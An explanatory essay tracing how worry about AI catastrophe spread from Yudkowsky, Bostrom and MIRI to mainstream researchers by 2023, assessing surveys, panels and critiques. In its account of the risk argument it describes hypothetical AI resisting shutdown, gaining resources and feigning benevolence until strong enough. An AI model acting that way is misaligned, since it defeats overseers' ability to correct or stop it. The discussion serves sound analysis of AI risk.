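# How concern about AI catastrophe moved from the fringe to the mainstream, and what the episode shows about minority error correction

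## What does it mean to call the AI-risk episode error correction?

AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, caused by AI systems. Around 2000, only a handful of people argued that it was a serious possibility. The best known were Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. They and their circle were a heterodox minority, meaning a small group whose view the recognised experts of the time reject or ignore. Two decades later, many of those experts shared at least part of the worry.

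Two documents show how far concern about AI catastrophe moved into the mainstream. Horvitz and Selman (2009), who chaired a panel of leading AI researchers, reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists, executives and public figures, including Horvitz, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

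Calling the episode error correction implies that people noticed a majority view was mistaken, gave it up for a better one and changed their conduct accordingly. This assumes that the old view was a mistake, which nobody can tell from a list of signatures, and that people changed their conduct as well as their opinions.

### The argument the early advocates made

The argument has four steps, most of which are older than the current technology. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces their history.

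The argument begins with the possibility that machines will come to exceed human ability. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people could. Its successors would be better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Early advocates relied heavily on this idea, but the rest of the argument does not require it. Machines that improved slowly would still come to exceed human ability, though people would have more time to react.

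Ability does not guarantee good goals. Bostrom argues that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, and calls this the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. In his well-known illustration, someone tells a machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory. A more careful instruction doesn't obviously help. If the machine is told to make one million paperclips and then shut down, it can never be quite certain of its count, so it has a reason to keep recounting, using more and more of the planet to do so. The example is deliberately silly, but if such a simple instruction can go wrong, one like "cure cancer" can probably go wrong in more ways.

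The next claim is that most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and resist shutdown. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro listed several such "drives", including drives to preserve itself, improve itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goals. Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence. A machine cannot finish its task once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even without malice or a survival instinct.

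The problem is also hard to solve through design. Burden summarises work by Nate Soares and colleagues on a system with an off button, where the designer must decide how much the system values letting people press it. If it values this less than carrying on, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If it values this more, it has a reason to behave so badly that its overseers press it. If the designer makes the two values exactly equal, the system has a reason to take large gambles and force a shutdown whenever the result is anything short of the best.

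The last step is irreversibility. Engineers usually learn from accidents, which is largely how aviation became safe. But if a system more capable than its makers resists correction, there may be no second attempt. A profession's change of mind therefore counts as error correction only if it comes before the catastrophe.

Each of these steps has serious critics. The classic version treats an advanced AI as an agent that maximises a single measure of value, but Burden notes that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave like that. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who was then spending a year on safety work at OpenAI, disputed orthogonality in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023). He granted that a brilliant machine devoted to paperclips could exist, but thought it would take some effort to separate intelligence from decent goals to that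 degree. He argued that education has tended to improve people's goals as well as their skills. He also doubted that powerful systems will have one fixed goal, since ChatGPT does not clearly have one.

These objections are strongest against the view that disaster is nearly certain. The argument requires all four steps to hold, so a reader who gives each one a 60% chance, assuming the previous steps hold, should put the chance of disaster at about 13%. That is far from certain, but it is still a much higher risk than anyone would accept from a bridge.

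### Three claims that people run together

"They were right about AI" can mean at least three things: that catastrophe is likely, that it is plausible enough to deserve serious work, or that the experts who dismissed the idea reasoned badly. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Whether catastrophe is likely is a question about credence, the probability a person gives to a claim. Yudkowsky and Soares express theirs in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

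Whether the possibility deserves serious work depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, bases his case partly on the stakes, arguing in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that even a small probability of catastrophe warrants attention when the possible harm is so large. Seth Finkelstein, a sceptical reader commenting under Aaronson's *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future* (2023), fairly objected that nobody can prove a negative, so a believer can always fall back on "you can't prove it won't happen" and then on the size of the disaster. That argument would support any scare. So besides a probability above zero, advocates need a mechanism that others can inspect and some work that might plausibly reduce the danger.

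Whether the dismissal was poorly reasoned depends on what people could have known at the time. A researcher in 2005 might have had sensible or silly reasons for rejecting a warning, whether or not it was true.

Aaronson's record shows how the three can diverge. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a blog post on Yudkowsky and Soares's book of that name, he recalls that in 2008 he followed the lead of most of his computer science colleagues, who found Yudkowsky's worries "comically premature". In March 2023 he gave a chance of around 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He gave a much higher figure for existential catastrophe from all causes, and expected AI to be involved somehow. Two months later he signed the extinction statement. By 2025 he wanted governments to become more cautious and wished he had reached that position earlier,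 but he was still "not nearly as confident" of doom as Yudkowsky and Soares. He doubted orthogonality in practice, and he suspected that physical bottlenecks would slow any machine trying to take over the world.

Aaronson rejects the claim that catastrophe is likely but accepts that the risk deserves serious work. He regrets that it took events to move him from his earlier dismissal, but he still stands by asking the worriers in 2008 what exactly they wanted him to do about it, even supposing they were right. That was a good question at the time. This suggests that the dismissal shouldn't be judged as a whole, since a person can have had both good and bad reasons for it.

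Some of the reasons do look weak in hindsight. Bart Selman, Horvitz's co-chair, later recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and that people found them too alarmist. The source of a warning is a reason to be cautious about it, but it doesn't answer any of the four steps.

Another complication is that the view that spread is often milder than the one the early advocates held. In *Reform AI Alignment* (2022), Aaronson divided the field, half in jest, into an Orthodox branch around Yudkowsky and MIRI and a Reform branch that by then included a large share of safety researchers in universities and companies. The Orthodox fear a deceptive machine that may go from harmless to lethal very quickly. The Reform branch takes that seriously but worries at least as much about people using AI as a weapon, and about a slow disaster that everyone can see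 coming and nobody has the incentive to stop. Some of the Orthodox thought this description unfair. *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, notes that the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz both recommended the Yudkowsky and Soares book to general readers while being much less certain of its main premise. The reviewer thought this a mistake, because different stories of how AI takes over call for different research and different policy. The objection is reasonable, since the growing number of people who are "worried about AI" may not agree with one another or with what Yudkowsky believed in 2001.

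### The four steps of a correction

For a mistaken majority view to give way properly, four things have to happen:

1. Someone notices the error.
2. Others hear of it.
3. Experts accept it.
4. Conduct changes.

Uptake is the spread of a minority view into expert, public and official opinion, whether or not the view is true. It covers only the middle two steps. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement, openly intended it to promote uptake. The Center wanted to open up discussion and create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk should be a global priority, but it doesn't commit signatories to doing anything.

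People can hear a warning years before they accept it. Bengio said in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that he had read books on AI safety and talked to people about it, but "didn't take it seriously" until after ChatGPT appeared. In his essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he conceded that he had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI.

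A view can also spread well ahead of people's understanding of it, because many defer to experts without judging the argument themselves. Everyone does this, and mostly they should. In a comment under Aaronson's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compared AI to vaccines. He wrote that most of the public supports vaccination without following the science, so the important thing is to convince the experts and the public will come along. That may be a sound strategy, but agreement gained this way is weak evidence that the concern is justified, since a thousand people who worry because Bengio worries add nothing to Bengio's own judgement. Deference also worked against the concern. Aaronson was a very able computer scientist in 2008, and by his own account he went along with his colleagues.

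The early advocates had an answer to people who judged them by appearances. In a 2017 reply to the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski, MIRI argued that someone who has heard the reasons of a person who seems like a crank, and can assess them, no longer needs to put much weight on how the person seems. This seems right for anyone who can assess the reasons, but it is less useful to a minister or journalist who can't tell a good argument about machine goals from a bad one and has little besides appearances to go on.

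The advocates would like to claim contrarian correctness, which means being right, for good reasons, against the expert opinion of the time. The reasons matter because a man who predicts a crash every year will be right in the year of the crash, but that doesn't make his advice on shares worth taking. Aaronson wrote that Yudkowsky could be arrogant and wildly overconfident and still deserve lasting credit for seeing the importance of the problem decades early, but added in brackets that maybe he "just placed a bet". A good bet and a good argument can look the same from outside, so telling them apart requires checking what the advocates wrote and when they wrote it.

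The word "right" is also awkward here, because no AI catastrophe has happened. If the claim is that one is likely, its absence so far is little evidence against it, because the advocates were talking about machines more capable than any yet built. If the claim is that the possibility deserved serious work, it could be correct even if the catastrophe never comes, just as buying fire insurance can be sensible even if the house never burns.

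### Why protect dissent if most dissenters are wrong?

John Stuart Mill gave the classic reasons for protecting dissent in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). The dissenter may be right, and anyone who silences him assumes their own infallibility. He may be partly right, in which case the accepted view needs the part of the truth he holds. Or he may be wrong and still useful, because people who never have to defend a true belief hold it as dogma and forget the reasons for it.

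Nobody banned the early advocates from publishing, but Mill was also concerned with social stigma. He thought it suppressed opinions more effectively than bans did in the England of his day, because it leads people to disguise an opinion or stop spreading it. Ridicule inside a profession works in much the same way. His second reason fits the AI case fairly well if the Reform branch is correct that the danger was real but exaggerated. His third reason now supports hearing the other side. Where concern about extinction has become the respectable opinion, objections from people who think it overblown keep others from accepting it without question.

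One part of Mill's case applies poorly to AI risk. Mill thought persecution could suppress a truth, but that people would keep rediscovering it over the ages until it appeared at a time when it could survive. That is reassuring in religion or astronomy, but if the last step of the advocates' argument is correct, people won't have ages in which to rediscover the truth about AI.

Against all this stands a plain objection: most dissenters are wrong. Experts have limited time, cranks are plentiful, and a profession that turned away every alarming outsider would seldom regret it. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, made the point against Yudkowsky and Soares, who fill their book with risks that people had wrongly played down. History is also full of predicted disasters that never came, he replied, from Malthus's population crisis to Y2K, the fear that computers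 would fail at the turn of the millennium. Yudkowsky himself once said that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. (Y2K is a doubtful item on that list. Programmers spent years repairing the code beforehand, and a warning that people heed can look like a false alarm afterwards.)

Shariatmadari went on to allow that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Dissenters can indeed have a bad record and still be right, which is consistent with Mill's argument that they should be heard, not necessarily believed. A bad record among dissenters is a reason to start with a low credence, and it partly excuses a busy expert who never looked into the matter. It is a much weaker excuse for an expert who read and could follow the argument but set it aside because of the people making it.

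## How was the concern received before 2014?

### From eminent scientists to the "visionary fringe"

The first people to suggest that machines might escape human control were respected scientists. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Science* that anyone who starts a machine they cannot stop should be sure its purpose is the one they really want. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, predicted an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

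These were passing remarks, and hardly anyone followed them up. In a 1950 passage that Burden quotes, Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views on thinking machines, though he defended conjecture as a source of research ideas.

By the 1990s the subject belonged mainly to futurists. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay and warned that the physical extinction of the human race was one possible result. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more optimistic about the same idea. He predicted 20,000 years' worth of progress in the 21st century and dated the singularity to 2045. Good's question about control had become tied to dated prophecies, and scientists reacted to the two together. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote *Our Final Century* about the ways in which humanity might not survive the century,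 but in it he placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture.

### A small institute with a large claim

The Singularity Institute took its name from this milieu. Yudkowsky, who was 20 and had no university degree, founded it to build advanced AI safely, not to warn people about it. He expected the first self-improving machine to gain nearly absolute power over the world, so he thought everything would depend on whether it was "Friendly", his word for reliably benefiting humanity. He later proposed that such a machine should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agreed. Burden finds no clear date when the institute turned from building AI to studying its dangers. Yudkowsky has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, so a computer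 scientist who looked at the institute in 2001 and decided against it was rejecting a plan that Yudkowsky also gave up.

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had Oxford's prestige and studied AI as one subject among several. Omohundro presented his paper on AI drives in 2008 at the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people across all kinds of intellectual work. AGI was a minority interest within AI at the time, so the paper reached few of the field's leaders. LessWrong, a community blog that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, started in 2009. The essays totaled more than a million words and were mostly about how to reason well.

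The money came from a few rich sympathisers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was a major donor to the Singularity Institute, and its supporters liked to mention Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The institute's 2009 budget was $541,080. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) acknowledged that the institute was too small to do all the research it wanted and said it hoped to seed work elsewhere.

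That short paper gives a fair idea of what a curious outsider could read by then. It built on Good and Omohundro, dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction, and added that an unsafe machine might pretend to be benevolent until it was strong enough to stop. Yudkowsky and colleagues answered the charge that all this was premature by saying that nobody knew how to build human-level AI, but nobody could rule out unforeseen advances either, so with stakes this high it made sense to plan for AI arriving within decades. That answer was modest and reasonable, but the remedy was much bolder. The institute wanted to design a machine whose good motives would survive a million rewrites of its own code, and it had little evidence that anyone could do so.

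### The profession's verdict in 2009

AI's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), looked at the question formally in 2008, when its president, Eric Horvitz, convened a panel on the field's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the leading AI researchers Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Barbara Grosz, but nobody from the Singularity Institute or Bostrom's institute. After some months of calls and emails, most of the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA.

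Horvitz and Selman noted limits to the comparison with the biologists, who had met during a moratorium and amid rapid discoveries. AI had made steady progress that its own researchers called somewhat disappointing. The panel's scepticism about loss of control came from one of its three subgroups. That subgroup also reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and reported "overall skepticism" about that idea and about a coming singularity.

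The interim report, published in August 2009, attributes the worry to lay people, futurists, and popular novels and films. Kurzweil is the only living writer it names in connection with the worry. It doesn't mention Omohundro's drives or Bostrom's work, and it offers no argument about whether a capable machine would have reason to resist shutdown. The panel may have discussed these ideas at Asilomar, but the report doesn't tell readers that a version of the argument did not involve robots.

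The subgroup wanted scientists to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, and to share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". But its members also agreed that it would be valuable to do more research on how to understand and verify what complex computer systems might do. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. The Singularity Institute could have endorsed these calls for research. Another subgroup considered criminals and hostile governments who might use AI to build malware that learns about its victims. The panel recommended defensive work before there was any evidence of such attacks, so its members did not object in principle to preparing for a danger nobody had yet seen.

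The promised rationale seems never to have appeared. The interim report says a final report was still to come, but AAAI's page about the study lists only the participants and some press coverage. When someone later wrote to panel member David McAllester to ask about progress in sharing the rationale, he replied that many people had supported the wording. He thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an AI chain reaction in the next few decades, and he said he was trying his hardest to bring one about. So at least one panel member disagreed with the reassuring verdict the panel published.

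### What individual researchers told Alexander Kruel

Individual answers show researchers' views more directly than a panel report does. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a contributor to LessWrong, began emailing questions to researchers. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* gathers answers from 37 people. He asked by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming no disaster interrupted progress. Twenty gave all three dates, and the median answers were 2025, 2035 and 2070.

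Kruel also asked how likely "badly done" AI, which he defined as AGI that can modify itself and that nobody has proved safe, was to cause human extinction. Most respondents seem to have found this implausible. Tim Finin put the probability at 0.001, Brandon Rohrer at under 1%, and Paul Cohen near zero. Pat Hayes said it was zero and called the idea ludicrous.

The low numbers are striking because the question already assumes that somebody has built the dangerous machine. The typical respondent who gave dates thought human-level AI was as likely as not by 2035. If those respondents were also calm about extinction, the usual explanation for the profession's calm, that human-level AI looked centuries away, can't be the whole reason. They must have thought that such a machine would behave tolerably or that people could deal with it if it didn't. Kevin Korb said something like the former, that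 there was every prospect of an AI behaving reasonably towards humans if anyone managed to build one.

In the oddest reply, Michael Dyer said that humans were certain to lose their dominance and would escape extinction only if their "robot masters" chose to keep some of them. This would be an AI catastrophe even if some people survived, but a tally of extinction estimates might not count it.

The sample is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general thought. Kruel chose whom to write to, and people with no interest in the subject had little reason to answer a blogger they didn't know. AI Impacts could classify 27 of the respondents by field, and 10 of those worked on AGI, a far larger share than in AI as a whole. AGI researchers probably expected human-level machines sooner than others in the field, which would make the median dates earlier. The page also gives no median for extinction,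 only a selection of answers that it describes as arbitrary. The interviews are better evidence of how researchers dismissed the idea, which was mostly in a sentence or two, than of how many did.

### An outsider who took the trouble

Few critics engaged with the argument at length. The most thorough was Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the American charity evaluator GiveWell, who was not an AI researcher. Donors kept asking him about the Singularity Institute. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but he did not think the institute was a good place to give money.

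The institute did not always help its own cause. When Karnofsky asked some of its people in February 2011 to describe everything it was doing, the first item was a plan by its president, Michael Vassar, for a panel of eminent experts to make sense of the literature on subjects such as nutrition (Karnofsky 2011).

In May 2011 Karnofsky spoke by phone with Tallinn. Dario Amodei, a young physicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), which records the call and the emails that followed, shows that Karnofsky was not persuaded. He said that designing safety tools for AGI at that point seemed like trying to design Facebook before the Internet, or even before the computer. Tallinn granted the point, but he put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and compared his position to having a terminal disease, where doing nothing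 is the worst choice. Karnofsky also expected teams working with narrower AI systems to overtake the institute's work well before AGI arrived.

Tallinn then compared their situation to defusing a bomb. Amodei's reply is the best short statement of a reasonable doubt from these years. He accepted the case for caution about dangerous possibilities, but he thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply to what actually happened. He said there might be no bomb, or one very different from the one they imagined, and the actions they thought would defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off.

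Karnofsky also had doubts about the people raising the concern. He saw few technical credentials or accomplishments among them, and suggested that people with special insight into AGI should be able to produce something useful along the way, such as better speech recognition. Tallinn thought this was like demanding that a cure for a fatal disease have a second commercial use. He vouched for the staff as very intelligent, but he was a major donor and so not a neutral judge.

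Much of the correspondence concerned what Karnofsky called a "Google Maps AGI". This program would work out from the user's request what counted as a good result, predict and score the outcome of each possible action, and display the best plan without carrying it out. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to seize resources or deceive anybody. Tallinn replied that its safety would be fragile, because anyone could attach a trivial second program that requested its plans and executed them. He also thought that competition would push rival groups to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that the program would be enormously dangerous in greedy hands, but argued that a greedy owner wouldn't bother with the institute's safety theory.

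Karnofsky and Tallinn each thought the other's position depended on too many things being true at once. In remarks reproduced in the forum post *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, Karnofsky concluded that they disagreed more about philosophy and how people would behave than about computer science. If he was right, AI researchers had less authority on the question than the AAAI panel assumed. But he also told Tallinn that a broad enough consensus among people who ought to know better than he did would change his mind, and no such consensus existed in 2011.

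### Karnofsky's 2012 critique and the replies

A year later Karnofsky published his conclusions on LessWrong, in front of the institute's own supporters. Amodei and Kruel were among those who read a draft. The post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, makes three objections to the institute's ideas and then complains about the organisation.

Karnofsky's first objection was that a machine built to pursue a "Friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous. Even if the institute had a formal proof that its design was safe, and a hundred of the best-qualified people alive had checked it, he put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched the machine on. Cryptographers have proved systems secure and later discovered that the proof was wrong, or that their definition of security left something out. A proof about a mind remaking the world would be harder to get right, and there would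 be no trial run. He thought complex plans without feedback usually fail.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director in late 2011, barely disputed this. He agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and added ways it might fail that Karnofsky hadn't listed. He argued that the objection mattered only if there was a safer alternative.

Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool, because it proposes a route and leaves the driving to the user. He wrote that nearly all software could work this way, so people should expect AGI to work this way too. He added that a tool could help its makers test ideas for a safe agent before they built one. He complained that the institute assumed AGI would be an agent with goals, and he found the same assumption in the definition of AI in Omohundro's paper.

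This drew the longest answer. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but hard to turn into safe mathematics. A plan for something important may be too complicated for anyone to check, so the designer tells the program to produce plans that people understand and predictions that come true. He used a LessWrong reader's example to show how this might go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky concluded that building a good tool would take the same specialists as building a good agent.

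Yudkowsky also denied that the institute had been negligent. He argued that Turing's and Good's successors had proposed many "obvious" solutions to the control problem, and tool AI was not among them. He disputed the claim that software normally waits for permission, since factory robots and high-frequency trading programs act on their own because asking a person would be too slow.

The point about trading programs is good, and it damages Karnofsky's claim that tools are the natural default. The suicide example is a weaker objection. It shows that a tool can go badly wrong, but Karnofsky had claimed only that tools are much safer than agents, and Yudkowsky did not entirely deny a difference. The reply also came late, since the institute was twelve years old when it wrote this first full answer to a question that had occurred to an intelligent charity analyst.

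Karnofsky's remaining objection to the ideas was that the institute's scenario needed a long chain of specific events. Narrower AI might first change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless, or "intelligent" and "safe" might turn out to mean much the same thing in practice, as they usually do when a programmer judges whether software works. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would end up irrelevant or meaningless. Muehlhauser answered that the institute wanted a team of experts who could tell which research was becoming obsolete, and that the case for such a team didn't depend on a sudden leap to superintelligence. This made the mission easier to defend but vaguer. Karnofsky responded that the broader an organisation's mission, the more impressive its people need to be.

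Karnofsky left out of his main case several objections he had heard from others: that AGI might be far off, that it might be less powerful than the institute supposed, or that it might prefer bargaining with humans to attacking them. He wrote that if those had been the only objections, he would have found the institute's case strong enough to justify investment. In his own first objection, he took for granted that an all-powerful machine pursuing a goal would probably be a disaster. He rejected the institute's solution largely because he took that danger seriously, and he called reducing extinction risks a promising cause for donors.

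Karnofsky's complaints about the organisation were harsher. The institute had not won the endorsements that a well-argued claim of this size should attract, and judging from their speeches, Thiel and Kurzweil did not share its main beliefs. Its staff seemed to think themselves unusually rational but had achieved little to show it. Karnofsky suspected that this led them to blame the listener when an argument failed to persuade. Someone had also stolen $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of its 2009 budget. Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of saving the world justified a donation. Karnofsky rejected that reasoning and noted that Yudkowsky and Vassar did too.

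Muehlhauser, who had reviewed the draft, said the objections were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but never clearly answered in the institute's writing. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, he wrote that before September 2011 the institute had lacked a strategic plan, a working donor database, and a list of the research problems its staff were working on. He thought his reforms had brought it up to a "basic" level. When Yudkowsky suggested that the improvements had needed money, Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, writing that most of them were in *Nonprofits for Dummies* and that the fault was "a gap in general rationality". He had felt uncomfortable asking people to donate when he first arrived as an intern.

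GiveWell did not recommend the institute. Karnofsky thought that withholding money from it would probably help its mission more than donating would, though he later changed his mind about much of what he wrote in 2012.

### Why people dismissed the concern

Critics dismissed the claim confidently but offered few arguments against it. The AAAI panel thought an intelligence explosion unlikely but never published its reasons, and Kruel's respondents mostly gave a number and a phrase. Amodei's doubt was a real argument, since people can do little about a warning too vague to connect with any actual machine. The case for tools was also a real argument, because it offered a way for AGI to arrive without the goals that made it frightening. But both were stronger objections to the institute's research than to the possibility of disaster. Philosophers were more willing than computer scientists to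 debate the claim in print. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers answered 26 responses to his earlier article analysing the intelligence explosion.

Doubts about the people raising the concern were often well founded. The institute was badly run, its founder had no credentials, and the subject was associated with Kurzweil's dated predictions and Hollywood's robots. How much this should count depends on the decision being made. A donor relies on the people running an organization, so the missing strategic plan and the theft gave GiveWell strong reasons to withhold support. But a computer scientist could judge Omohundro's paper without knowing about the institute's bookkeeping.

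Lack of interest probably explains more of the silence than either. In 2012 the leading AI textbook gave the subject three and a half pages, by Yudkowsky's count. The computer scientist Alon Halevy said he wasn't at all concerned about whether AI would be friendly, because making a system reasonably intelligent was so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy. This view is natural for someone who spends the day trying to get a program to do anything clever, but it assumes an answer to the question the advocates were asking. Most researchers had given the question even less thought. Tallinn told Karnofsky by email that the developers of narrow AI he talked to were usually unaware of the safety questions, and that those who knew of them could often trace their awareness to the Singularity Institute.

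## How did the concern become mainstream by 2023, and where does it stand now?

### New spokesmen, 2013 to 2015

In 2013 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, began to speak publicly about the risk of losing control of AI, starting with a panel at one of the field's main conferences. The early advocates now had an ally whom AI researchers could not call an outsider. Russell had co-written the field's leading textbook, in which Yudkowsky had counted three and a half pages on the subject.

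GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) records Russell's view of why his colleagues had paid so little attention to AI risk. He had run a workshop on the subject in the late 1990s and came away thinking that few of them cared about the long-term effects of major advances. He thought they associated the danger with science fiction and with a fringe that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Some took talk of risk as an attack on the field, and most had nearer problems to work on. Nobody had a rigorous framework for studying the question, so curious researchers had no obvious place to start. Russell said the AAAI panel had mainly thought the technology too far off to be of present concern, which may be the rationale the panel never published. He thought this excuse had weakened because progress in many parts of AI had since accelerated.

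In April 2014 Russell co-wrote an article for the general press with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. They argued that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, while its long-term effects depend on whether anyone can control it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed a few months later, with a recommendation from Bill Gates on the back cover. In October Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

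Hawking, Gates and Musk brought fame to the cause, but none of them was an AI researcher. Many AI researchers criticised Bostrom's book or dismissed it as philosophy. Still, Oxford University Press had now published the argument at length, so a sceptic who wanted to answer it no longer had to start with a million words of blog posts.

The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce threats to humanity's survival, then sought AI researchers' signatures for an open letter. It circulated the letter at its first conference, in Puerto Rico over the first weekend of January 2015, and published it on 12 January. More than 150 people signed at first, including the founders of the AI company DeepMind, Russell's co-author Peter Norvig, and Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel.

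The letter was mild, praising the possible benefits of AI and calling for research on avoiding "pitfalls". The attached twelve-page research agenda went further and, echoing Horvitz, raised the question of how people might lose control of a superintelligence. Tegmark was looking for common ground between people who feared extinction and people like Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who thought one-sided press coverage was maligning the field. Etzioni signed, so a signature from 2015 is evidence that the signer wanted safety research, but very little evidence that they feared a catastrophe. Some of the 2009 panel had wanted similar research. The difference in 2015 was that well-known AI researchers signed alongside people who talked openly about human extinction.

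### Overpopulation on Mars

Much of the profession was unmoved. Andrew Ng, another member of the 2009 panel, said that worrying about the danger was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies that the problem could arise one day, but that it was far too early to work on it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning (the method behind most of the recent progress), also played down the risk at this time. Some younger machine-learning researchers discounted even Russell, because they associated him with an older style of AI.

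The sharpest public dispute came in 2016, when Etzioni published "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" in *MIT Technology Review*. In a one-question survey, he had asked AAAI fellows when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. Of those who replied, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

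Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), pointing out that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, and Etzioni had used that answer as evidence that experts were not worried. Bostrom also thought the dates in his own expert surveys were on the early side, and he wrote in his book that its argument doesn't depend on a breakthrough being near.

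They were right on the main point, that a person can expect superintelligence in 2050 and fear it now. But the survey they cited in return was weaker evidence than they made it sound. In Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would prove either "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Combining the two answers hides how many respondents feared existential catastrophe. A researcher who expected only mass unemployment would have counted towards that majority. Etzioni's question also had some value, since the expected date of superintelligence affects how urgently people need to act, even if it can't show that there is no danger.

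Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an unnamed AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said all three agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not defend the inference from "not within 25 years" to "not a threat".

Dafoe belonged to a team that had already asked several hundred machine-learning researchers the question Etzioni left out. The team had collected the answers in May and June of that year but did not publish them until 2017.

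In 2016 Dario Amodei, who had found talk of "friendly" AI too vague in 2011, was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper described accidents that could happen with ordinary machine learning, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because its goal didn't include leaving vases intact. A leading machine-learning conference also held its first workshop on AI safety that year. Young researchers could now work on AI safety without professing any belief about superintelligence, and most uninterested colleagues were at least polite about it.

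### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and over the next year people with far more standing than the early advocates publicly said they were worried. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had asked only for research in its 2015 open letter, published a second letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed it.

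At the start of May, Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on his employer. Later that month, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested keeping it to a sentence so that more people could agree on it. More than 100 professors of AI signed, including Hinton and Bengio but not LeCun, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Selman also signed, so both chairs of the panel that had reassured the public in 2009 now supported the statement.

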